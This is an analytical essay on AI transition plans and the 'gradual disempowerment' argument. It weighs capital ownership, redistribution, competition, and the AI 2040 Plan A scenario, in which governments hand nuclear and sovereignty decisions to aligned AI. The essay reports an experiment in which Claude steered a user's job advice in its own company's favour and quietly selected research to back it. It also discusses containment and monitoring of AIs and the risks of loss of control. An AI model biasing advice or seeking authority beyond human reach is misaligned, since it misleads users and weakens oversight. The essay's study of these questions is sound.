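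Such payments could prevent much hardship. They would add little to recipients' bargaining power, because the fund is a wholly owned company and receiving its money doesn't give people a vote in it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed giving citizens keys to computing power so that they would have something to withhold when bargaining. However, Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, which removes one way the fund could increase the company's influence.

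It is also uncertain how firmly Anthropic's broader aims bind it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say they exist to benefit humanity. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance that benefit against its shareholders' interests. Before the company's stock-market launch, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the filing left it some "wiggle room". The company's safety rules are weaker than they were, but they still specify what staff should do when a model crosses a threshold, while a pillar only states a hoped-for outcome.

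### Oversight and pace

OpenAI's concern for democracy also appears mostly outside its safety frameworks. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among its principles and help for workers during the economic transition among its priorities. On August 18, the day it announced new safeguards for Astra, the company published *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, which describes an initiative to give democratic oversight bodies the expertise and tools to understand how governments use AI for national security.

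That contributes directly to human influence over the state. A legislative committee can't object to what a security agency's AI is doing if it can't follow it, and in case 3 the rulers would rely on the committee's inability to do so. The initiative would do less about case 4 if the overseers came to depend on AI to tell them what the agency's AI was doing. They would then need some way to check the answer, ideally with people who had done such work themselves.

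Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants new laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements that AI legislation should contain:

- developers have to assess the risks of their models
- models undergo testing and auditing
- independent evaluators work inside the companies
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people
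- governments pace the most advanced development

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. In an earlier essay, he proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

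Most of this is about avoiding disasters, and the evaluators would look for the same dangers the thresholds cover. The speed limits could do more by giving elected governments a say in how fast AI replaces people, which may be the most important economic decision of the period. A government could use the extra time to decide which work and which public decisions should stay with people, though none of the five elements, as Amodei names them, includes this.

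## The argument that people can lose influence even if alignment succeeds

How much that omission matters depends on whether anything like case 4 could happen. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest argument that it could. The paper argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever tried to take power. The researchers published it in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position* (2025), that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

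Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI. They call an economy aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They therefore argue that AI systems might still produce a misaligned society even if they all do what their users ask.

### The premises

The argument has five steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas.
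2. AI will remove most of that need, because those who replace people with AI will outcompete those who don't.
3. The tools people use to steer society on purpose, such as votes, purchases and strikes, will get weaker too.
4. Losses of influence over the economy, the state and culture will make one another worse.
5. Eventually people will have no way to win their influence back.

Every society so far has needed people, which makes that need easy to overlook. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and can pay for it because the customer does useful work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of all spending on output, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar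 income and can listen less to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Culture's need for people has also been a safeguard, since an ideology that ruined all its believers tended to die out with them.

Several pressures would push people out of these roles. A company that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't. Training an accountant takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few such obligations apply to AI. Students who expect a machine to take a job stop training for it, which leaves fewer people able to do it and speeds up the change. Governments also worry about falling behind their rivals, and they may like having officials who never take bribes or build a following of their own.

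As people become easier to replace, their deliberate choices have less influence. A strike does little if AI can do the work, and a boycott does little if the boycotters have hardly any money. An industry that once struggled to hire because people thought it harmful could use AI instead. Politicians might still make every decision while relying on AI to suggest laws, draft them and explain what existing ones mean. AI would also help institutions that already profit from something bad for people pursue that profit more effectively.

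Culture could drift in a similar way once machines help to create and spread it. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, which hadn't helped ideas spread before.

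According to the fourth premise, the connections that might let the economy, the state and culture keep one another in check can also spread problems between them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one area can also shift the weakness to another. If a government replaces lost wages with a basic income, people depend on it for their living even though it no longer depends on their taxes. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts in culture, where people form the values they later use to govern the state and the economy. As an example, it credits social media recommendation algorithms with shifting election results, but the 2014 work on algorithms it cites is thin support for so large a claim.

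Permanence is the hardest premise to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Handing over decisions isn't enough, since people do that all the time and can still change the rules or take the decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this case is different because people would be losing votes, protests and strikes, which are their means of correction. That is plausible, but they also list the tipping points as an open research question, and nobody knows how little influence a population can have and still recover.

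### Relative and absolute loss

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever, but they control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People can buy more, but most activity serves other ends | People can't afford necessities such as food or energy |
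| Culture | Human art thrives in a niche, while AI makes most of what people watch and read | Culture makes no sense to people or works against them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but citizens can't really affect policy | The state protects its own power and treats citizens as a nuisance or a threat |

An invented example shows how people can get richer and lose influence at the same time. In it, the population and the general price level stay the same.

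| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share that households direct | 70% | 10% |
| Household spending | 70 | 200 |
| Spending directed by others | 30 | 1,800 |

Suppose households can buy nearly three times as much as before, but their share of total spending has fallen from 70% to 10%. Companies deciding what to build would then give much less weight to what households want and much more to what buyers of data centres want.

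The loss could become absolute if people also had to compete for something they need and nobody can make more of. Suppose the country has 100 units of land, households need 40 of them to feed themselves, and each buyer gets land in proportion to their bid. At first, the other buyers spend a tenth of their budget on land. Before the boom they bid 3, so households can get their 40 units for 2. After the boom they bid 180, so households have to bid 120. Households would still have 80 left for everything else, compared with 68 before.

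Now suppose the other buyers double their bid to 360 because they want land for solar farms. Households would have to bid 240 to get enough land to feed themselves, but they have only 200. Even if they spent all of it on land, they would get about 36 units and go hungry, although neither their income nor total output had fallen.

This result depends on who owns the land and who makes the laws. Households that owned the land would collect the higher rents, and a government could reserve 40 units for farming. Much of the debate is therefore about whether people would keep their property and votes, and whether these would still give them any power.

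Some people wouldn't count a relative loss of influence as a failure. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, points out that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But if the AI, or the institution it works for, later stopped caring about those things, people who had given up most of their influence would no longer be able to make it protect them.

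### Good advice and who would take it

The first objection Kulveit and colleagues received to *Gradual Disempowerment* was that aligned AI would warn people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised it on LessWrong, an online forum. He argued that if everyone could have AI that really represented them, at little extra cost, it would tell them that they were losing power and what they could do about it. Leaders who learned that a new system of government would sideline them would choose a different one. A co-author agreed that this was an obvious objection and that the paper hadn't directly addressed it.

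Kulveit replies by asking whose AI it would be. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and he expects those systems to serve the institutions that made them. He thinks even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. He imagines a citizen whose AI confirms that people are losing their influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then declines to assist because government-aligned overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

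Greenblatt doubted that powerful people would wait that long. He expected shareholders, board members and officials to ask whether a change would make them lose their positions, and thought self-interest would be enough to make them act. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, has argued the opposite in general terms elsewhere. A participant in the same discussion argued similarly that when AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes days to consult its humans will lose to one that doesn't.

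Another reply came from Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety and was torn on the question. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that AI that satisfies people's foolish preferences won't supply the wisdom they lack. Someone who would rather not question a cherished belief will get an assistant that leaves the belief alone. Developers could build AI that nudges people towards better judgment, but that AI would be steering its users, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them in charge.

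The number of people who take good advice also matters. One participant suggested that if only 1% did, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold but wouldn't disappear, because that 1% would keep theirs. Byrnes answered that some problems can't be solved unless almost everybody cooperates. For example, a race will continue if half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to it but the other half think the idea is stupid.

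Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies find truthful AI embarrassing, and eventually hardly anyone offers truthful AI. He still thinks this is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to answers they can't check.

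The objection is strongest for people who already have power. A president who learns in time that a reform will make the presidency meaningless can block it. Davidson therefore finds the threat convincing mainly when AI is misaligned or when a few people end up with all the power, as in case 3. He guesses that aligned AI leaving everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Kulveit disagrees, at least if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of.

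Ordinary citizens are in a weaker position. In case 4, each of them could receive an honest warning and still be unable to do anything useful about it. A warning would help them only if AI also helped them organise while they still had something to bargain with.

### Owning the capital

Davidson's main economic objection is that people will still own the machines. If AIs don't earn wages, all income will go to the people who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying should push their pay down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax away more than half of anything left over. People wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because AI could invest their money for them.

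In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues against relying on capital ownership to preserve human influence. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best. Their land mattered less than the new factories and railways. Most of the growth went to new firms, which outsiders found hard to invest in. Landlords also charged industrialists too little because they couldn't tell how much a site was worth to them.

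Small losses of this kind compound. If newcomers take 1% of the incumbents' share in each round of growth, the incumbents keep 0.99ⁿ of their original share after n rounds. That is half after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. If newcomers take 10% each time, the incumbents are down to a tenth after 22 rounds. Rapid growth would shorten the rounds, so the same losses would happen sooner.

However, these losses matter for humanity as a whole only if the new owners are AIs, because when one person's fortune replaces another's, people still own everything. Davidson sees no competitive reason to let AIs own capital, since an owner can have AI run the entire business and still keep the profits. Millidge agrees that there is little direct incentive to build fully independent AI agents, but he worries that economic pressure will slowly give them more autonomy. A law against AI owning property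 would therefore be a useful protection for as long as it lasted. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected such assumptions to start failing over AI rights.

Millidge's last point applies even if AI owns nothing. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers do, and they would know even less about one that AI ran at high speed. Kulveit compares them to the British king, who has very little say over how much revenue the tax authority collects in his name or where the money goes. A reader replied that kings hadn't lost their power quietly, which makes the history look more like a takeover than a gradual drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind.

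Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing but still make money from them. This is a good reason to expect owners to stay rich, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay in charge, since an investor can collect dividends for decades without influencing any decisions.

A larger problem with relying on ownership is that most people own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42% owned no shares. The poorer half hold about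 half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and AI won't make a cheap house more productive.

Some of the best investments aren't open to the public either. In 2025 a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A reader answered that the same rules would restrict AIs at least as much. Both points are right, and together they suggest that ownership would mainly protect people who are already rich. If the 10% that households direct in the invented economy belonged almost entirely to a few thousand families, most people would have lost much more than the table shows.

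Millidge's comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* observed that aristocrats could have tried to stop the Industrial Revolution to preserve their position, and few people today wish they had. The reader thinks AIs may deserve to inherit the future much as human children do. Whether they do depends on whether AIs have interests that count morally and whether the future they made would contain anything worth having.

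### Taxes, votes and protest

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that voters could tax the owners if ownership leaves most people with little. It says governments could help people who lose their jobs or pay everyone a basic income, and that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

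Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts. High taxes would no longer discourage hard work, since hardly anyone would be working, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages. Trammell and Patel also think societies might find a new way to spread power once work no longer does so. They point out that when the physical labour that kept people fit disappeared, the sensible response was to start going to the gym.

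The new source of power that Trammell and Patel suggest, the ability to destroy things, is less reassuring. Many people could have this power even when nobody needs workers, since AI might help more people do serious harm, for example by engineering biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope people would have enough of it to demand a say, but not enough to cause a global disaster. But every plan that tries to prevent misuse aims to keep dangerous abilities from ordinary people, so a government could hardly pursue both policies fully.

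Taxing capital is also difficult in practice because capital can move to another country. If investors put all their new investment in the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as its rival in about a decade at a 5% annual return, or within a year at a 100% return. *Capital in the 22nd Century* therefore calls for international agreement on taxes, and predicts that agreement will become harder to reach as a country that attracts capital grows strong enough to ignore the others.

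Kulveit and colleagues would reply that redistribution makes people dependent on the state just when the state has less reason to listen to them. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit (2025) complains that people always seem to look for the solution in a different part of society from the one being discussed. People who hear about the problem in the economy say the state will redistribute, people who hear about it in the state say democratic culture will protect the state, and people who hear about it in culture look for an economic or political remedy. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but AI would weaken all three at once.

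Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since it already enforces everyone's property rights. One reply in the paper's defense was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might starve. As a partial solution, Davidson proposes that the government give everyone some capital once, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new payment every year. Like the compute keys that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, this would make people harder to ignore, but it would still need courts that upheld their ownership.

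These remedies all assume that governments act in time. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote Senator Bernie Sanders complaining in 2026 that Congress had not passed one significant law to address AI's impacts. Congress still might, and mass unemployment would make legislators focus on the problem, but workers would have the most leverage before they lost their jobs.

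People might also resist losing influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would counteract this, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects strikes, political movements, countermovements and serious conflict. Some countries would adopt AI much faster than others, and trends could reverse. People would also react to what they expected AI to do, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank, so the upheaval might come before the technology they feared.

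This is a strong criticism of the claim that people will inevitably lose influence, but a weaker one of the claim that they could, since conflict doesn't always end well for those who start with less power. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider protest, and warns that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Whether people win would depend heavily on timing, since strikes and refused orders work only while employers and armies still need people.

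People also have to want to resist. Davidson expects them to keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they will pay for what helps them flourish and copy those who are doing well. Kulveit thinks this treats people's wishes as fixed, when culture forms them. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, it can change what they are willing to pay for. One reader suspected this advantage would have limits, because if AI can cheaply make content about as engaging as content can be, a small group promoting human interests might compete well with a much richer opponent. Nobody has good evidence yet about who is right.

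### Agreements between competitors

The argument depends largely on competition, so an agreement to limit competition could stop the process. Davidson thinks such an agreement should be fairly easy to reach. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its promises. Truthful AI could explain the danger and help check that everyone was complying. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese leaders and a handful of chief executives would all knowingly compete until they had lost everything.

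Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would probably be temporary. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that gave up AI's economic benefits could end up weaker than countries whose people had lost their influence. In a reply to Davidson, one of them added that cooperation creates a new dispute over how to divide the gains, which has no clearly correct answer. Leaders may also think in shorter terms than Davidson assumes. Some might happily accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left their AI unconstrained.

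Davidson himself raised another difficulty. Before one country's AI can confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise, it may need to inspect the other AI's code and training data. The second country won't allow that until it is sure the inspector isn't a spy, so neither can go first.

An agreement among a few leaders could also leave most people unprotected, because the leaders would have strong reasons to protect their own positions and much less reason to protect ordinary people. For example, two governments could agree to slow the automation of their armies and senior officials while letting everyone else lose their jobs. Davidson's argument is therefore more reassuring about humanity as a whole than about most individuals.

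### Two defences of leaving it out

Planners could accept all of this and still have good reasons to say little about it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* notes that someone might not consider the problem pressing because survival comes first and aligned AI can help with the rest. Davidson adds that a takeover or a coup may be impossible to stop by the time anyone notices it, whereas a gradual loss would give people years to understand it and respond, with better tools than they have now.

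The defence is clearly strong, because dead people have no influence and a government that has just lost control of its AI won't carry out reforms such as redesigning its tax system. How much attention the problem deserves also depends on how likely it is, and the guesses, none of which is derived from data, vary widely. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gives a 50% chance that people will gradually give up control to AI and go extinct as a result. A participant in the LessWrong discussion put gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at around 40%, and a direct takeover at about 10% after precautions, while Davidson's guess points the other way.

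This defence justifies leaving the problem out only if three assumptions hold. The aligned AI must answer to people who want the public to keep its influence, it must arrive before the public has lost the means to act on its advice, and the measures used to get through the dangerous period must not already have settled who has influence. Kulveit thinks the second assumption is likely to fail, because weaker AI will have spread through companies and governments and changed their goals before superintelligence exists. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how the third could fail. A committee takes control to prevent a catastrophe, and everyone else then has to hope that it will give up that control. Who commands the AI under a plan strongly affects who will have influence later, even if the plan doesn't discuss the subject.

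The other defence is that no single plan has to cover everything. A commenter on Kulveit's *Shell Games* essay took this position. They couldn't refute the argument and didn't know what to do about it, but they had plenty of ideas for technical alignment. They would therefore keep working on alignment, and thought some other people should consider working on gradual disempowerment. Google DeepMind's technical safety paper sets structural risks aside on the basis of a similar division of labour.

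A plan can cover only alignment if someone else is working on how people keep their influence, if the two efforts fit together, and if nobody mistakes the success of one for the success of the whole. In early 2025 it was doubtful that anyone was doing the other part. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggested measures including human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates to argue for people's interests, but didn't regard these as a plan. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to their paper, also reported that no good solution had been proposed. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant who had spent two years asking people at the leading AI companies, including founders, about life after AGI had found little beyond solving alignment and avoiding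 an arms race. The closest thing to a plan was a checklist by Sam Bowman, an AI safety researcher, which barely covered power, the state or what people would do.

Kulveit suggested in February 2025 that companies had little incentive to address this gap in their plans. They had built the plans around technical risks, where they had some influence, and it was unclear whether they could do much about other risks. He also guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. These were one critic's impressions, and the literature has grown since. The transition plan *AI 2040*, published eighteen months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, includes an attempt to specify who would hold power once the AI was aligned.

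## AI 2040: Plan A and the handover of authority to aligned AI

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes who would hold power once AI is aligned. Human governments keep the final say over everything until about 2040. They then give aligned AI the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, and keep running the rest. By then, hardly any Americans have paid work, and most live on a government payment that has made them very rich.

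Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team worries most about loss of control to AI, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists and other weak actors. Plan A is meant to prevent most of these, but the jobs still disappear, so the plan has to deal with the consequences. Kokotajlo expects people to lose political power after they lose their jobs, because their influence depends on their money, their freedom to leave the country and their usefulness to the army as well as on their votes. The team therefore counts something close to case 4 as a problem, although it ranks fourth out of five.

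The team's members put the chance of governments following Plan A, or something like it, at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo cites a risk of total catastrophe of about 15% even if governments do follow it.

### The deal and the pause

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander writes that the team estimates inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies have to publish how they train their models, which helps rivals in other countries catch up, and the resulting AIs are available to everyone in the world.

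If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing power built since it began. To do this without starting a war, America might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada. This resembles MAIM's threat of sabotage, except that both sides agree to it in advance.

The two countries let AI improve up to a capability limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the top human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Until people can trust them, strict containment and monitoring limit the harm they could do. If the research fails, governments can extend the pause, and Kokotajlo stresses that nothing would force them to hand over authority.

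The pause has no fixed end, but it couldn't last forever because it would become riskier over time. Alexander explains that a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might produce its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. Better algorithms would also make cheating easier, and arms treaties tend to break down.

### Income without work

AI can keep affecting jobs while its abilities are paused, because companies can keep making copies. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents running continuously at 20 times human speed in the early 2030s, which do as much thinking as 1.2 billion people who never sleep. In the scenario, robots then take over physical work, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

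Economic growth reaches about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments decide to limit it to roughly one doubling a year. One reason is that when growth is this fast, small differences in growth rates soon become dangerous. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. The ratio of America's economy to China's then rises by 25% a year, and after ten years it is about nine times what it was at the start.

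Governments enforce the limit by requiring permits for computing power and robots. The American government distributes most of the permit fees among all adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga and Alexander give different amounts for the dividend, perhaps partly because Alexander adjusts for extreme deflation.

| Year | Yearly dividend per person, Benzinga | Yearly dividend per person, *Introducing Plan A* |
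|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | Not yet started |
| 2033 | No figure | $25,000 |
| 2035 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| 2040 | $10 million | No figure |

Paying the lower 2035 figure to some 270 million American adults would cost about $270 trillion, more than eight times America's current GDP. The American government also pays adults in most other countries an average of $1,200 at first and $10,000 by 2035, when a Brazilian would receive a hundredth of what an American does. China is excluded because it has its own AI boom.

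According to a footnote to the scenario, which a reader quoted in response to the AI Futures Project's announcement, the average human's real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s. World output grows by the same factor, which is between seven and eight doublings in ten years and so fits the limit on growth. Because people's wealth keeps up with the economy, Plan A would on average avoid the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but there would still be a very large gap between Americans and almost everyone else.

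### What the dividend depends on

Once a country no longer needs its people's labour, their income has to come from property or from a political decision. The dividend comes from an unusually fragile political decision, because the permits are valuable only while governments keep them scarce.

Suppose a robot earns its owner $100,000 a year and costs $20,000 a year to build and run. A company would pay up to $80,000 a year for a permit to use it. Without a limit, companies would keep adding robots until each one earned little more than it cost, and a permit would be worth almost nothing. A government that gave in to companies lobbying for more robots could therefore shrink the dividend without voting to cut it.

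A collapse of the deal with China would be much worse. If computing power had doubled seven times since the deal began, destroying everything built since then would remove more than 99% of it. The country would lose the permit fees and the machines that did nearly all the work, at a time when 92% of its people had no job. Destroying the computers would protect people from a renewed race but leave them without an income. Voters would therefore have a very strong reason to keep the deal, and a foreign government that could end it would know that they did.

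The dividend has the advantage of being large enough to save. Someone who received $1 million and invested half would soon own substantial property, and a later government would find it harder to take that away than to stop a payment. Kokotajlo argues that the dividend and the limit on growth would spread financial power more widely than unrestricted growth would. That seems right, provided that people invest early and the courts protect what they own. But if a government stopped paying, its citizens could sue or vote it out, but not go on strike, because the dividend gives them nothing to withhold, unlike the keys to computing power that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

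### Advice to voters

The plan relies heavily on votes, so the team wants voters to have excellent advice. AI forecasters would predict what a policy would do, and honest AI advisers would answer people's questions about it. Kokotajlo hopes this would make propaganda less effective and help people notice that they were losing power in time to stop it. According to *ai 2040 plan a thread*, Ryan Greenblatt is one of the scenario's six authors. He had objected to *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that aligned AI would warn people.

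Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that the advisers would serve whoever built them, and Kokotajlo shares this worry. He describes an experiment in which a user was choosing between a better-paid job and one they felt passionate about. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. It also quietly selected research to show the user in support of its recommendation. A bias like this could swing an election if it affected what millions of voters heard about a candidate, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had put it there on purpose.

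His remedy is to publish the whole training process of every leading model. He compares this to a food's ingredient list, which doesn't make the food healthy but lets other people check what is in it. Experts at universities and rival companies could look for hidden biases and secret loyalties, and a voter who distrusted one adviser could switch to another of similar quality. The team also wants to ban superpersuasion, meaning AI far better than people at changing minds.

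This is the most complete answer to Kulveit's objection in any of the plans, but it works better against deliberate bias than against dependence. People would still think at human speed while their advisers thought 100 times faster. Kokotajlo expects politics to change very rapidly as a result, with AIs often the first to think of new ideologies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happened, voters could compare advice from five honest advisers and still be unable to judge it.

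Some of the tools could also help a dictator. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors arrive in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to take lie detector tests. "AI 2040: Plan A" acknowledges that rulers might instead use the detectors to find potential whistleblowers among their staff. Asked in an interview whether full transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't be enough.

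### What governments hand over around 2040

Alexander divides government into two layers. The "sovereignty layer" includes control of nuclear weapons and other powers that could end the deal or start a war. The "policy layer" is everyday government. Once researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, AI takes over the sovereignty layer and people keep the policy layer. He argues that, by then, the greatest remaining dangers come from humans. A president might attempt a coup, or one country might secretly break the deal.

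The AIs that take over are not yet superintelligent. In the scenario they start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, but Alexander says the timing is for the sake of the story. He would let them wait until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

| Decision | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use nuclear weapons | Human leaders | AI |
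| How fast AI improves | The American and Chinese governments | Largely AI, which judges when superintelligence is safe |
| Everyday policy | Human governments | Human governments |
| Which values AI has | Countries, companies or individuals, after a long debate | AIs bargain with one another over conflicts |
| How to use space | Mostly undecided | Superintelligent AI, in consultation with human governments |

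The boundary between the layers can be unclear. Suppose voters elect a president who promises to close half the country's data centres. That sounds like everyday policy, but it could upset the balance with China and threaten the deal. If the AI decides which layer a question belongs to, it has some power over every question, much as a constitutional court does. If the president decides, a president planning a coup could classify it as everyday policy.

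The roughly four-fifths of humanity who live outside the two leading powers would have much less say throughout. Alexander describes their countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which receive a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. People there would have no vote on how fast AI replaced them, though they could vote on what their own governments did with the money.

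### What people could still change or take back

By 2037, America under Plan A looks a lot like case 4. Elections take place, people are rich, and AI does nearly all the work. The two could differ in whether votes still have an effect. Under Plan A, voters could in principle change the size of the dividend, tighten the limit on growth, restrict AI in politics or refuse to end the pause. They would have better information than any electorate in history, and their government would have to publish how it trained its AI.

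But voters would depend on their government's willingness to obey them. A government can't easily ignore an election when officials and soldiers can refuse its orders, but by 2037 AI would be doing much of their work. Voters would also find it much easier to spend more of the wealth than to slow the process that creates it. A country that wanted most of its human jobs back would have to give up much of its dividend, and it would fall behind countries that kept their robots.

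Plan A therefore protects against case 4 better than any of the earlier plans, but doesn't rule it out. The protections are strongest in the early 2030s, when people still have work and the deal depends on their support. Kokotajlo claims only that Plan A would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives his team considered would, not that power would be less concentrated than it is today.

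The handover resembles case 5, in which citizens debate the question for years and then vote on it. Alexander's account also includes a long debate, about the AIs' values, but "we" hand over the sovereignty layer once "we're very certain", and he doesn't describe a referendum. An elected president might sign the agreement, but voters might have chosen that president for other reasons. China has no competitive national elections, so its leadership would decide.

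Taking the authority back would be even harder. The handover is useful because no president can overrule the AI during a coup, but if an ordinary vote could reverse it, a president who had rigged an election could too. Making it irreversible would bind people born in 2050 to a decision they had no part in. An aligned AI might be able to tell a fair vote to dismiss it from a fraudulent one, but it would then be judging its own dismissal. Requiring two fair elections several years apart, with human observers, would reduce the problem. Somebody would still have to make sure the AI obeyed the result, even though it would control the weapons by then.

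Plan A's principle of reversibility doesn't help here because it concerns computing power and the danger of a renewed race. Destroying data centres would return the world to something like its earlier balance of forces, but it wouldn't give voters back authority they had already transferred.

### The division of space

The scenario's longest-lasting decisions concern the resources of other stars. The superintelligent AIs work with human governments to plan the best future they can, and an auction helps decide who gets how many galaxies. Readers describe a system in which everyone on Earth gets a sellable ticket worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

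*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this would make the distribution of wealth before AGI permanent. Rich people would buy other people's galaxies, and those who sold would become an underclass forever, though a rich one by 2026 standards. The objection comes from someone who would otherwise be grateful for the scenario's future and thinks it better than at least 95% of the likely ones.

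Another reader doubted that enough money existed to buy more than a small minority of the tickets, since everyone would suddenly own an enormous asset. If that is right, the division might stay fairly equal. A lot would depend on when people could sell. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply before they knew what the vouchers were worth. A ban on selling galaxies for the first century would be an easy protection to add.

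Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes a suggestion in the scenario's space governance supplement that every probe sent to another star should carry a superintelligent AI to stop the colony from seizing other people's property. Forethought reasons that the distances are too great to punish violations afterwards, so each star system would need a guardian that nobody could challenge. The guardian would protect small owners as well as large ones, but it would also protect the original division of property from everyone who later thought it unjust, and no electorate could dismiss it.

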